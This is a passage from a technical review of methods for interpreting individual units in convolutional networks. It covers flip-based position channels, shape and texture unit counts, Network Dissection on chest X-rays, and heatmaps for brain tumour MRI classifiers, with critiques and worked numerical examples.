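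The score also grows with the size of a channel's outputs. A channel that goes from 100 to 95 outranks one that goes from 2 to 0, although the second has lost its entire output. The ranking can miss channels that respond to positions mirroring doesn't change. For example, a channel that responds only to objects at the top of the frame, or only to objects in the middle, can score close to zero.

To find channels tied to one side, Islam and colleagues used street photographs with pedestrians only in the left half. They subtracted each channel's output for the mirror image from its output for the original and kept the sign. The channels with the largest positive average differences were the "left" channels. They found the "right" channels in the same way, using photographs with pedestrians only on the right.

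### Switching off the top-ranked channels

The ablation experiments used DeepLabv3, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. Its score is the mean intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a label is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and the score averages this over all labels. The intact network scored 74.0%. Setting the 100 top-ranked of its 2,048 channels to zero lowered the score to 71.9%, compared with 73.4% for 100 random channels. With 500 channels set to zero, the score was 64.7% for the top-ranked channels and 70.5% for random ones.

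This shows that the network relies more on channels with high flip scores than on channels in general, but not that it relies on them for position. Those channels may also have larger outputs than random ones, and removing a very active channel would probably do more damage whatever it encodes.

The side-specific result is more informative. Removing ten "left" channels lowered the score on the left half of the image by 0.6 percentage points, while removing ten "right" channels lowered it by 0.08. As more channels were removed, losing the left ones still lowered that score the most, followed by the overall position channels and then the right ones. But perspective could also explain this. In a photograph taken along a street, kerbs and rooflines on the left slope the opposite way from those on the right. A channel that responds to edges with one slope would rank as a "left" channel and matter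 more on the left, even if it didn't encode position.

Islam and colleagues also removed 100 channels from each of three pedestrian detectors. In Faster-RCNN, an overall error score rose from 30.3 to 31.9 when they removed random channels and to 34.4 when they removed the top-ranked ones. The gap between random and top-ranked channels was much smaller in CSP, where the score rose from 37.6 to 38.1 and 38.8 respectively.

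All these networks have to output where things are, so some reliance on position is unsurprising, whereas a classifier has to output only what is present. The evidence that classifiers use position comes from shifting their input images, which doesn't identify the channels involved.

### Estimating how many units carry shape

Finding channels that carry an object's outline requires a different kind of image pair. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to render each photograph of a single object in five textures. The same photograph in two textures made a "shape" pair, and photographs of two different kinds of object in one texture made a "texture" pair. By shape they meant an object's silhouette.

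If a unit responds to shape, its activations for the two members of a shape pair should rise and fall together. Suppose a unit's activations for four objects are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the first texture and 3, 5, 5 and 7 in the second. The Pearson correlation, ρ, is 12/√(20 × 8) = 0.95. If its activations for four texture pairs are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 6, 4, 4, 6, the correlation is 0, so the unit responds to shape but not to texture.

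Islam and colleagues used the correlation to estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one number reduces uncertainty about another. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the mutual information is at least −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or about 1.15 for the unit above. They ranked individual units by this quantity.

To get from correlations to a number of units, they followed Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. The shape score S is the sum of all N units' correlations over shape pairs, and the texture score T is the same sum over texture pairs. A baseline of N stands for everything else. The number of units assigned to shape is then

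N × exp(S) / (exp(S) + exp(T) + exp(N))

with exp(T) on top for texture. Here is an invented layer of four units, the first being the one above.

| Unit | Correlation over shape pairs | Correlation over texture pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The formula assigns 7.4/(7.4 + 12.2 + 54.6), or 10%, of the layer to shape and 16% to texture. Yet two of the four units follow shape closely and three follow texture, with unit 2 following both. The formula calculates these shares from totals, not by counting units identified as shape or texture units.

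The shares also depend heavily on scale. With the same average correlations in a layer of 2,048 units, S would be 1,024 and the baseline 2,048, and shape's share would be practically zero. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, Islam and colleagues reported 349 shape units and 692 texture units out of 2,048. Unscaled sums would give those figures only if the average correlation exceeded 0.999 for both properties. They presumably rescaled the scores first, which makes comparisons between networks more meaningful than any single count.

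| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary photographs | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50, trained on both, then on ordinary ones | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet, limited to 33-pixel patches | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, limited to 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |

The differences go in the expected direction. Repainted photographs make texture useless for naming the object, and a network trained on them has more of its last layer assigned to shape. Most of the increase appears late in the network. The two ResNet-50s have almost identical shape shares in their first three stages, but in the last stage the share is 17.0% for the one trained on ordinary photographs and 26.2% for the one trained on repainted ones. BagNets, which can't combine evidence across a whole outline, have less assigned to shape. But a network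 limited to 9-pixel patches is still assigned 276 shape units, even though it can hardly encode silhouettes. The formula never gives a property zero units, and small patches of a shape pair share bits of contour.

Network Dissection, which compares each unit's map with regions people have outlined, found 499 texture units in the ordinary ResNet-50 instead of 692, and 537 in the most restricted BagNet instead of 841. Islam and colleagues accept that the absolute numbers depend on each method's settings.

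A more serious problem is that both images in a shape pair come from the same photograph, so they share the object's position, size and class as well as its shape. A unit that outputs 1 when the object is on the left and 0 otherwise would have a correlation of 1 over shape pairs and near zero over texture pairs, which come from different photographs. The method would therefore count a pure position unit as a shape unit.

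### Reading an outline from frozen units

Islam and colleagues measured how much of an object's outline a network encodes, which a count of shape units doesn't show. They froze the network and trained a small read-out module, with one or three convolutional layers, to predict which pixels belong to an object. With three layers, the mean IoU was 79.8% for a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, 58.0% for a frozen network with random weights, and 82.2% when they trained the whole network for the task. The read-out can therefore recover a rough outline from a network that has learned nothing, so the evidence for learned shape is the rise from 58.0% to 79.8%.

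The network trained on repainted photographs had 536 shape units and the ordinary network had 349, but more shape units didn't always give a better outline. The network trained on repainted photographs scored 76.4% on ordinary photographs, which was lower than the ordinary network. On repainted photographs it scored higher, with 60.3% against 45.7%. These scores fell to 26.4% and 8.5% when the read-out also had to name the object at each pixel, so an outline didn't guarantee recognition.

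Islam and colleagues then tested the individual rankings. When they trained a read-out on only the top-ranked units, texture units worked better in the ordinary network and shape units worked better in the one trained on repainted photographs. They also removed units that fed into read-outs they had already trained. The table gives the outline scores; "residual" units are those assigned to neither property.

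| Units removed | Ordinary network | Network trained on repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 76.4 |
| 100 shape | 68.8 | 64.6 |
| 100 texture | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| 100 residual | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| 300 shape | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| 300 texture | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 300 residual | 62.9 | 62.3 |

If the shape units carried the outline, removing them should do the most damage. Removing 100 units does almost the same damage whichever label they have. When 300 are removed from the ordinary network, losing shape units does the most damage, but only slightly more than losing residual units. In the network trained on repainted photographs, losing texture units does more damage than losing shape units. That network's scores for naming the object at each pixel fit the labels somewhat better. They fell from 53.7% to 25.8% without 300 shape units, 27.9% without the texture units and 30.1% without the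 residual units. The two networks' scores may not be strictly comparable, because the starting scores match a one-layer read-out for the first network and a three-layer one for the second.

These tests concern a read-out that Islam and colleagues added, so they do not show whether the classifier itself uses the shape units to identify objects.

### Later work on shape and texture

A single channel may carry structure where it responds strongly and texture where it responds weakly, so dividing channels into shape and texture groups may be the wrong approach. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, kept only the strongest responses within each channel's map and set the rest to zero. Images reconstructed from the strongest responses showed the layout of a scene, while those from the weaker responses showed local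 texture. Keeping only the top 10% or 20% of responses also made AlexNet and VGG-16 favour shape more, without retraining.

Repainted images also have problems. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that style transfer spreads texture over the whole frame, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. The researchers whited out the background, and as they gradually restored it, a ResNet-50's preference for texture increased.

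*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used set of images, repainted by style transfer to combine one object's shape with another's texture. Networks' accuracy on the "shape" half tracked their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and the "texture" half still contained some shape. People often disagreed about what the textures were, with agreement beyond chance of 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. These figures don't apply directly to Islam and colleagues, who made their own image pairs. But they also used style transfer to separate texture from silhouettes, so their pairs could easily have the same faults.

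### Mirrored hearts and repainted nodules

Published uses of either 2021 method on the units of a medical classifier are hard to find, and both methods would need substantial changes. Flipping a street scene usually gives another plausible street scene, but flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, since it normally lies mostly towards the patient's left. The flip also moves and reverses the "L" or "R" marker that identifies the side. The flip score would therefore mix position in the image with anatomy, and a unit that responds to the heart's outline or to the marker could get a high score without encoding where a lesion lies.

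Flipping affects images of other organs differently. Left and right retinas are roughly mirror images, so *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) flips every right-eye photograph to look like a left eye. A unit's flip score on retinal photographs could therefore reflect which eye the image seems to show. Heart MRI scans come in different orientations because equipment and scanning habits vary. *Orientation recognition and correction of Cardiac MRI with deep neural network* (2022) trains a network to recognise eight of them, including both kinds of mirror image. A high flip score in such a network might only mean that the unit detects orientation.

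Training can also hide position from the flip test. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for COVID-19 Detection Using Chest X-Rays* (2020) flips each training image with a probability of 50%, as the chest X-ray classifier CheXNet did. This pushes a network to give the same answer for an X-ray and its mirror image, which would tend to lower flip scores. The network could still encode whether a shadow lies at the top or bottom of the lung, or near the midline or the ribs, because a left-right flip preserves these. The flip test could therefore miss information that matters to doctors, such as whether a nodule is in an upper lobe, where it is more likely to be cancerous.

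Shifting the whole X-ray a few pixels would be a cleaner test of position in the image, because it leaves the anatomy intact. Testing location in the body would require moving the lesion without changing anything around it.

Shape and texture are even harder to vary separately in lesions. Style transfer would change the texture of the ribs and vessels as well as the nodule, and it could blur the fine lines that make up spiculation or add false ones. Texture also matters for diagnosis, since radiologists distinguish solid nodules from hazy ones, and a hazy nodule may have no sharp outline to preserve. A 6 mm nodule is only about 8 pixels across, which leaves little room for any texture.

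Trivedi, Muppalla and Pathak (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, tried to isolate outline more directly, using masks that preserved each skin lesion's shape. A network trained on the masked images did no better than networks trained on images without clinically meaningful information. This could mean that the outline added little, or that the networks were already relying on other regularities in the dataset.

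The closest medical test of shape and texture comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They degraded one property at a time, instead of using image pairs, and measured the loss of accuracy in ResNet-50s trained on five medical collections, which included chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal photographs. They shuffled square patches of the image to disrupt shape, smoothed it to reduce texture and removed its colour. Disrupting shape generally reduced accuracy less than it did in networks for ordinary photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy for most of the collections, but not for the chest X-rays, which had no colour to remove.

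Burgert and colleagues measured whole classifiers, so their results don't identify individual units. Shuffling the patches of a chest X-ray breaks up the outline of the heart and also scatters the pieces across the frame. If accuracy drops, the network may have depended on shape, location or both.

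## Chest X-rays: comparing units with outlined findings

Image pairs are an awkward way to study the units of a chest X-ray classifier, because flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. Researchers can instead use unaltered X-rays and check whether a unit is active where a radiologist has marked disease. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) developed this kind of comparison for ordinary photographs. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar and colleagues, 2021) applied it to chest X-rays and counted the units that qualified as detectors of particular findings.

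### Scoring a unit by overlap

Network Dissection starts with probe images in which people have outlined the things a unit might respond to. The researcher runs every image through the network and sets a separate threshold for each unit, which only 0.5% of the activations across all positions in all of that unit's maps exceed. Because the thresholds are separate, units with large outputs don't have the advantage they had in the flip score.

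The maps are much smaller than the images. In a network whose last maps are 7 × 7, each value stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224-pixel image. The researcher enlarges each map to the size of its image, filling in the gaps by interpolation, and the pixels above the threshold form the unit's mask. The unit's score for a finding is the same IoU that graded the street-scene network, with the pixels added up over a set of images before dividing:

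IoU = (total pixels in both mask and outline) / (total pixels in mask, outline or both)

Suppose a unit's mask covers 300 pixels of an X-ray, a radiologist's box covers 1,200, and they share 60. Together they cover 300 + 1,200 − 60 = 1,440 pixels, so the IoU is 60/1,440, or 0.042. The usual cut-off for calling a unit a detector is 0.04, so this unit would qualify if it did equally well on the other images. Yet four fifths of its mask lies outside the box, and the mask covers only a twentieth of the box. A unit that meets the cut-off for several labels is assigned the one with the highest IoU.

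*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and points out that even the best example units in the original paper have an IoU of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism by showing that moving the cut-off changed how many detectors each network had, but not which networks had more. They also asked people to judge the labels, showing them 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted. Among the units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

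Those raters saw only the regions that activated a unit most, so they couldn't see how often the unit missed the object it supposedly detected. Gale and colleagues tested the highest-scoring "bus" unit from each of three networks on whole photographs. None came close to the standard, which required three quarters of a unit's top 60 images to show buses, and at least one unit had no buses in its top 60.

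The best evidence that the labels are meaningful, despite the low IoU threshold of 0.04, comes from a different experiment by Bau and colleagues. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures held exactly the same information, so a classifier could have done just as well with them, but they matched 80% fewer distinct photographic concepts.

### More detectors, same accuracy

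Khakzar and colleagues used boxes from a large collection of chest X-rays published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and masks from a set of COVID-19 X-rays. Few of the NIH images have boxes because drawing them takes a radiologist's time. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) lists the number with boxes for five findings.

| Finding | NIH images with the label | Images with a box |
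|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 2,776 | 146 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 11,559 | 180 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 13,317 | 153 |
| Mass | 5,782 | 85 |
| Nodule | 6,331 | 79 |

A score for "nodule" therefore depends on at most 79 images, and a nodule can be smaller than one block of a 7 × 7 map.

Some findings are so rare that a network can miss nearly all of them and still make few mistakes in training. A common remedy is to give mistakes on rare findings more weight. When Khakzar and colleagues did this, the network had 100 detectors instead of 65, but its AUC didn't improve.

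The weighted network may represent disease more clearly, even if it diagnoses no better, but the detector count alone can't establish this because it depends on a sharp cut-off. If the scores of 35 units rose from 0.039 to 0.041, the network would gain 35 detectors even though their masks had hardly changed. The distribution of scores would show whether this happened. Bau and colleagues had already found that detector counts and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised one network's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced its number of detectors.

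Khakzar and colleagues also found detectors in networks trained without labels for individual findings. One network had learned only to tell healthy X-rays from unhealthy ones, and another had learned to predict severity scores for COVID-19. Nothing in the training labels distinguished an effusion from an enlarged heart, so if a unit came to mark effusions anyway, the distinction must have helped the network with its task.

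But a much cruder unit could get the same label. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray, and many diseases make part of them look white. When a patient is upright, fluid collects at the bottom of the chest, so a unit that responds to any white area low in the lungs would overlap with many effusion boxes, as well as boxes for atelectasis or pneumonia in the same region. Network Dissection would give the unit whichever label scored highest. If that label were "effusion", it would be too specific a name for what the unit does.

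### What an untrained network would score

Working out how many of these detectors come from learning requires the count for an untrained network. Random kernels can still respond to dark areas or to the borders between dark and light areas, and a chest X-ray has large dark and light regions in predictable places. Islam and colleagues recovered a rough outline of objects from a network with random weights, which shows how much of an image's layout survives without training.

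Khakzar and colleagues included an "initial model" in their comparison, but they give no count for it and don't specify whether its weights were random or came from pretraining, meaning earlier training on other images. The initial count would show how many detectors the overlap test finds without any learning if the weights were random, or how many the network already had before training on these X-rays if it was pretrained. Khakzar and colleagues also studied how pretraining affects the number of detectors. Any such comparison needs initial counts for both random and pretrained weights, since some of a pretrained network's detectors may come from the earlier images.

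In their results, the number of detectors for the left lung fell during training, which suggests that the baseline is well above zero for some labels. The initial model must have had some units that marked the left lung, and training on chest disease reduced their number. With photographs, by contrast, Bau and colleagues saw detectors for objects and their parts begin to appear only after about 10,000 training steps. The left lung is always a dark area on the same side of the X-ray, whereas cars and lamps can appear anywhere in a photograph.

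A fair report of 100 detectors in a trained network would subtract, for each label, the number found in an untrained network. If the untrained network had no nodule detectors and 25 lung detectors, and the trained network had 30 of each, the subtraction would leave 30 nodule detectors but only 5 lung detectors.

### The heart is always in the same place

The biggest problem with the overlap score is that Khakzar and colleagues summed pixels only over X-rays that contain the finding. A unit could mark the same area in every healthy X-ray without lowering its score.

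Bau and colleagues used a broader rule. For an object such as a lamp, they summed over every image in which people had labelled any object, so a unit's score fell if it marked a region in a photograph without a lamp. Even that rule would leave out healthy X-rays, because they have no boxes.

The restricted sum matters most for the heart, because the heart lies in nearly the same place in everyone. Experiments with padding showed that a convolutional network can encode position through its channels, so a unit could be active in the lower middle of the frame regardless of what appears there. Its mask would fall inside the box around almost every enlarged heart and also on almost every normal heart, but the score would include only the enlarged ones.

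Whether such a unit reaches an IoU of 0.04 depends on the size of the box. Suppose the unit marks 0.5% of every image, all of it inside the box. Its IoU is then 0.005 divided by the share of the image that the box covers, which exceeds 0.04 only if the box covers less than an eighth of the image. For larger boxes, a unit tied purely to position would fail. To pass, it would need to mark a bigger area in patients with enlarged hearts. A unit that responds to the pale tissue of any heart would do that, because an enlarged heart has more of that tissue.

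The table below illustrates the effect with invented units. The probe set has 100 X-rays with an enlarged heart and 900 without. Each image is 224 pixels wide, and each box covers 5,000 pixels, about a tenth of the image. Under the 0.5% threshold, every unit marks about 250 pixels per image on average. In the X-rays with an enlarged heart, all of each unit's marks lie inside the boxes.

| What the unit responds to | Pixels marked, enlarged heart | Pixels marked, normal heart | IoU, enlarged hearts only | IoU, all images |
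|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed place | 250 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Any heart, more to large ones | 500 | 222 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| Enlarged hearts only | 2,500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the restricted sum, all the units count as detectors of an enlarged heart. Adding the other 900 images rules out the position unit but not the unit that responds to every heart, which still scores well above the 0.04 cut-off. The cut-off is so low that a unit can pass even if it marks the wrong thing in nine images out of ten. The large gap between scores of 0.071 and 0.50 is lost when researchers only count detectors, because both units pass.

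The flaw also shows up in one of two simple tests that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes for checking whether a score distinguishes good labels from bad ones. In the first, the researcher deletes half of the correct labels at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the second, the researcher adds as many false labels as there are true ones. The score should fall in both. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, and IoU was one of them, but it was summed over the whole probe set. If a researcher deletes the boxes from half of the X-rays and then sums only over those that still have boxes, the others drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the score stays about the same. The restricted IoU would therefore fail the test for labels that are too narrow, such as "enlarged heart" for a unit that responds to all hearts.

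This problem is smaller for findings whose location varies between patients. A nodule can lie almost anywhere in either lung, so a unit tied to one place would miss most of the boxes. A given IoU is therefore more convincing evidence of a nodule detector than of an enlarged-heart detector, though small boxes and coarse maps make nodules harder to match.

### Separating the finding from its usual place

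Testing a supposed heart detector properly would take several comparisons. The simplest is to include X-rays without the finding and treat each as having an empty outline. Researchers would have to leave out X-rays that have the finding but no box, such as the 2,630 other NIH images labelled with cardiomegaly, because otherwise they would count the unit's correct responses as errors.

Tests of units on photographs also need images without the feature. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) named 64 units of a scene-classification network and tested the names on new images from a web search. A name was confirmed if at least 80% of the matching images activated the unit, and 32 units passed. The "snowy mountain" unit was active for 95% of snowy mountain images, but also for 53% of the other images.

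To test whether a unit follows each patient's anatomy, a researcher could give every X-ray the box of another patient with the same finding and calculate the IoU again. A unit that marks the centre of every heart would score almost the same, because nearly all the swapped boxes contain that spot, while a unit whose mask follows the edge of each enlarged heart would score lower. If the third unit in the table had 2,000 of its 2,500 pixels inside the swapped boxes, its IoU would fall from 0.50 to 2,000/5,500, or 0.36.

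Like the flip score, shifting the whole X-ray would distinguish units that respond to position in the image from units that respond to anatomy. A shift of 32 pixels moves the heart by one position on a 7 × 7 map, and the mask of a unit that responds to the heart should move with it.

Testing more than one threshold would also help. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) uses precision-recall curves to compare heat maps from chest X-ray classifiers with outlines of disease. These curves show, at each possible threshold, how much of the marked area lies inside the outline and how much of the outline is marked. A similar curve for each unit would show whether it overlaps the outline only at the 0.5% threshold.

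None of these tests would show whether the classifier uses the unit, a limitation the 2023 critique of Network Dissection also points out. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tested this by removing units from a scene classifier. The four units whose removal most reduced its accuracy on ski resorts responded to things typical of ski resorts. The same experiment on a chest X-ray network could show whether the units labelled "cardiomegaly" matter for diagnosing it.

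### Later work on chest X-ray units

Kim, Ahn and Kim (2024), in *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain*, retested the 2021 overlap method on a network trained on the NIH X-rays. They started with the final layer, where the correct name for each unit is already known because each unit outputs the score for one finding. The overlap method named none of these units correctly. Their own method, MAMMI, named about 29% correctly. It collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, then uses a model trained on X-rays and text to find the best-matching noun from a set of radiology reports.

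The test that produced the zero may have been unfair to Network Dissection, the older method. Network Dissection needs a map, but the final layer of such a network normally outputs single numbers, and Kim and colleagues don't explain how they got around this. They also developed a competing method, although one of them worked on the 2021 study too.

Their other comparison is closer to what the method was designed for. They picked the unit in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to a diagnosis of consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), and did the same for atelectasis. MAMMI labelled the units "consolidation" and "atelectasis". The overlap method labelled both "cardiomediastinum", the heart and the structures around it.

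Two units are a very small sample, and Kim and colleagues chose them for their importance to a diagnosis, which doesn't prove that the units respond to it. Still, this is the sort of mistake we would expect if a large structure in a fixed place can overlap with the areas where units are active, even when those units respond to something else. MAMMI also has weaknesses, since it considers only images that strongly activate a unit and doesn't check where in the image the unit is active.

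Two studies from 2025 examine features other than the network's original units. The concept-vector study that lists the NIH boxes represents a finding as a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations, and draws a heat map from it. In the examples it discusses, the maps worked better for large findings such as an enlarged heart than for smaller ones such as atelectasis. Size alone could explain this, but the heart's fixed position may also make it easier to mark.

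*CXR-LanIC* (2025) starts from 1.5 million candidate features instead of a layer's own channels, and keeps about 500 to 1,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. Each feature had to be active for few images, and its name had to fit at least 80% of new examples, as judged by a model that reads both images and text. The selection also favoured patterns related to five diagnoses, including cardiomegaly and effusion. The clinical names are therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose the features. If the new examples of "enlarged cardiac silhouette" are all images that activate the feature, the agreement rate can't show how many other enlarged hearts it misses.

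## Brain MRI: separating a tumour's place from its shape

On a chest X-ray, a unit that responds to one location can be mistaken for a detector of enlarged hearts, because the heart's position varies little between patients. Brain tumours cause a similar problem, because each common type has a typical location and shape.

### How far location alone could take a classifier

In *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2015) classified tumours in MRI slices as meningiomas, gliomas or pituitary tumours. They analysed a margin of tissue around each tumour as well as the tumour itself, because the surroundings offer clues to its type. According to *Retrieval of Brain Tumors by Adaptive Spatial Pooling and Fisher Vector Representation*, meningiomas usually lie next to the skull, grey matter and the fluid around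 the brain; gliomas typically involve white matter; and pituitary tumours lie next to an air-filled sinus, the carotid arteries and the crossing of the optic nerves.

The scans from Cheng's group became a widely used public collection. According to *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery*, it has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, of which 1,426 show gliomas, 930 pituitary tumours and 708 meningiomas. Calling every tumour a glioma would be right for 46.5% of the slices. A classifier that identified every pituitary tumour by its location and called the rest gliomas would be right for 76.9%. If it instead used distance from the skull to tell gliomas from meningiomas, and was right for 80% of them, its overall accuracy would reach 86% without using outline or texture.

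The 80% is only a guess, but the real figure would be easy to measure. The collection includes an outline of every tumour, so researchers could train a classifier on just the position of each tumour's centre.

Location in the image is a weaker clue here than location in the body because the collection mixes slice directions. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Model for Brain Tumour Classification* counts 994 horizontal slices, 1,025 that divide left from right and 1,045 that divide front from back. The pituitary is near the centre of a horizontal slice but well below the centre of the others. *MM-NeuroOnco* (2026) combines several collections with mixed slice directions, so it avoids anatomical location and describes tumours by features such as size and outline. A network can still work out location in the body from the neighbouring tissue, whatever the slice direction.

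Some tumours don't fit this pattern. *XMorph* (2026) measures each tumour's distance from the skull, and its examples include a meningioma deep in the brain, whose nearest point is 69 pixels from the skull, and a glioma that touches the skull.

Classifiers' mistakes are consistent with some reliance on location. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification*, trained six networks on images from four public collections, including Cheng's. Their most accurate network in cross-validation, ShuffleNetV2, confused gliomas with meningiomas 373 times but with pituitary tumours 29 times. Gliomas and meningiomas can both occur in the upper part of the brain, and they seldom occur where pituitary tumours do. But gliomas may also look more like meningiomas than like pituitary tumours, which would produce the same mistakes.

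### What a heatmap leaves out

Several recent studies use heatmaps to argue that a tumour classifier has learned the right features. They use Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. For each channel in a late layer, Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would change if each value in the channel's map rose slightly. The average of these changes over all positions is the channel's weight, α. If A₁ is the first channel's map, A₂ the second's and so on, then

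heatmap = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + α₃A₃ + …

with every negative value replaced by zero. This resembles the class maps of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, but it also works for networks that don't end in global average pooling.

Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, gave the bright area in their heatmaps a clinical interpretation for each class. The bright area lay within one hemisphere for gliomas, near the brain's outer edge for meningiomas and low in the centre for pituitary tumours. Gupta and Gupta, whose meningioma heatmaps were brightest over the tumour, near the skull, went further and took this to suggest that the network had learned features of shape and boundary instead of overall texture.

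A heatmap that highlights a tumour doesn't show which of its properties the network used, because the tumour's outline, texture, brightness and location all occur in the same part of the image. Suppose a tumour fills one cell of the map. In one network, a unit that responds to smooth outlines outputs 4 in that cell and has an α of 0.5. In another, a unit that responds to any bright tissue beside the skull outputs 2 and has an α of 1. Both heatmaps have a value of 2 over the tumour and 0 elsewhere, although the first network uses shape and the second uses brightness and location.

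Gupta and Monga's heatmaps also combine 1,536 channels into a single 8 × 8 grid, so a bright area could come from one channel or from hundreds, and the heatmap doesn't show which. Each cell covers about 37 × 37 pixels of the 299 × 299 image, which is too coarse to show whether the network followed a ragged edge.

Heatmaps can still catch some errors. A map that is brightest over lettering in the corner of a scan would be a good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But a map that is brightest over the tumour doesn't rule out every irrelevant cue. In *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI Using Two-Phase EfficientNetB3 Fine-Tuning*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2026) showed heatmaps for one correctly classified image per class and concluded that their network had learned anatomically grounded representations instead of spurious artefacts. The heatmap for the image without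 a tumour was spread widely, and they interpreted this as the network correctly encoding the absence of disease.

A network that recognised an image's source could produce a similar map. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines a four-class collection in which all the images without tumours come from one source and the tumours from others. A classifier given only features that contained no anatomy, such as information in the file header, separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 95.9%. On all four classes, it scored 65.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and adding summaries of overall brightness raised this to 83.0%. An image classifier doesn't receive the file header, but it does receive brightness, and a cue present across the whole image could easily give a diffuse heatmap. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers,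 and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports that almost all the tumour-free images in its collection also come from one source.

A network whose heatmaps highlight the right regions can still fail on scans from a new source, as Gupta and Gupta acknowledged. Their ShuffleNetV2 was 98.4% accurate in cross-validation, but its accuracy fell to 66.2% when they trained it without one collection and tested it on that collection. Gupta and Monga likewise warned that their heatmaps neither show that the explanations are faithful nor rule out spurious correlations.

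### Filters in networks that outline tumours

Two older studies looked at individual filters, but in segmentation networks, which label every point of a scan as tumour or healthy tissue. A segmentation network, unlike a classifier, has to output where things are, so some of its units must carry information about location. The same is true of the networks that labelled street scenes.

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, trained three networks to outline gliomas and their parts. They then applied Network Dissection, the overlap method that Khakzar and colleagues later used on chest X-rays. They found filters whose active areas matched the whole tumour, the swelling around it (oedema), and the white and grey matter. The match with white and grey matter is the most interesting because the networks were trained without labels for healthy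 tissue. But Natekar and colleagues had no outlines of that tissue either, so they identified the filter by eye.

Before scoring each filter's mask, they also removed everything except the largest active region inside the brain. This would hide many of the filter's responses to other things. A shape detector would respond more strongly to ragged tumours than to smooth ones, or the reverse. A filter that marks the whole tumour marks both kinds alike, so it isn't a shape detector, even if its mask follows the outline closely.

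In *Efficient Multi-Scale 3D CNN with fully connected CRF for Accurate Brain Lesion* (2016), Kamnitsas, Ledig and colleagues reported something closer to location units. Their network processed each scan along two pathways, one at full resolution and one at low resolution with a wider view. They observed that units in the low-resolution pathway became better at localising, and that some of their maps were active across broad areas of the brain. Similar patterns appeared in the deepest hidden layers, and the researchers took this as a sign that the patterns helped with segmentation.

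Kamnitsas and colleagues believed that these units gave the network a useful bias about place. For example, large bruises after a head injury tend to occur towards the front and sides of the brain. This is plausible, since a wider view includes more of the anatomy that identifies a location. But their evidence is a set of example maps from one patient, which they selected because the1 maps had an intuitive explanation, and they noted that many other patterns were difficult to interpret. A unit that responded to a particular tissue could also be active across a broad area in that patient. Researchers would need maps from many patients, including some with unusual anatomy, to tell whether a unit responds to place or to tissue.

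### Generating an image from a unit

With real tumours, nobody knows in advance which properties a network has learned, so Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) used artificial lesions of known shape in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*. They took 136,080 horizontal slices from the brain scans of 1,854 mostly healthy people and added lesions to about half of the slices. The lesions were circles with blurred edges in one version of the data and squares with sharp edges in the other.

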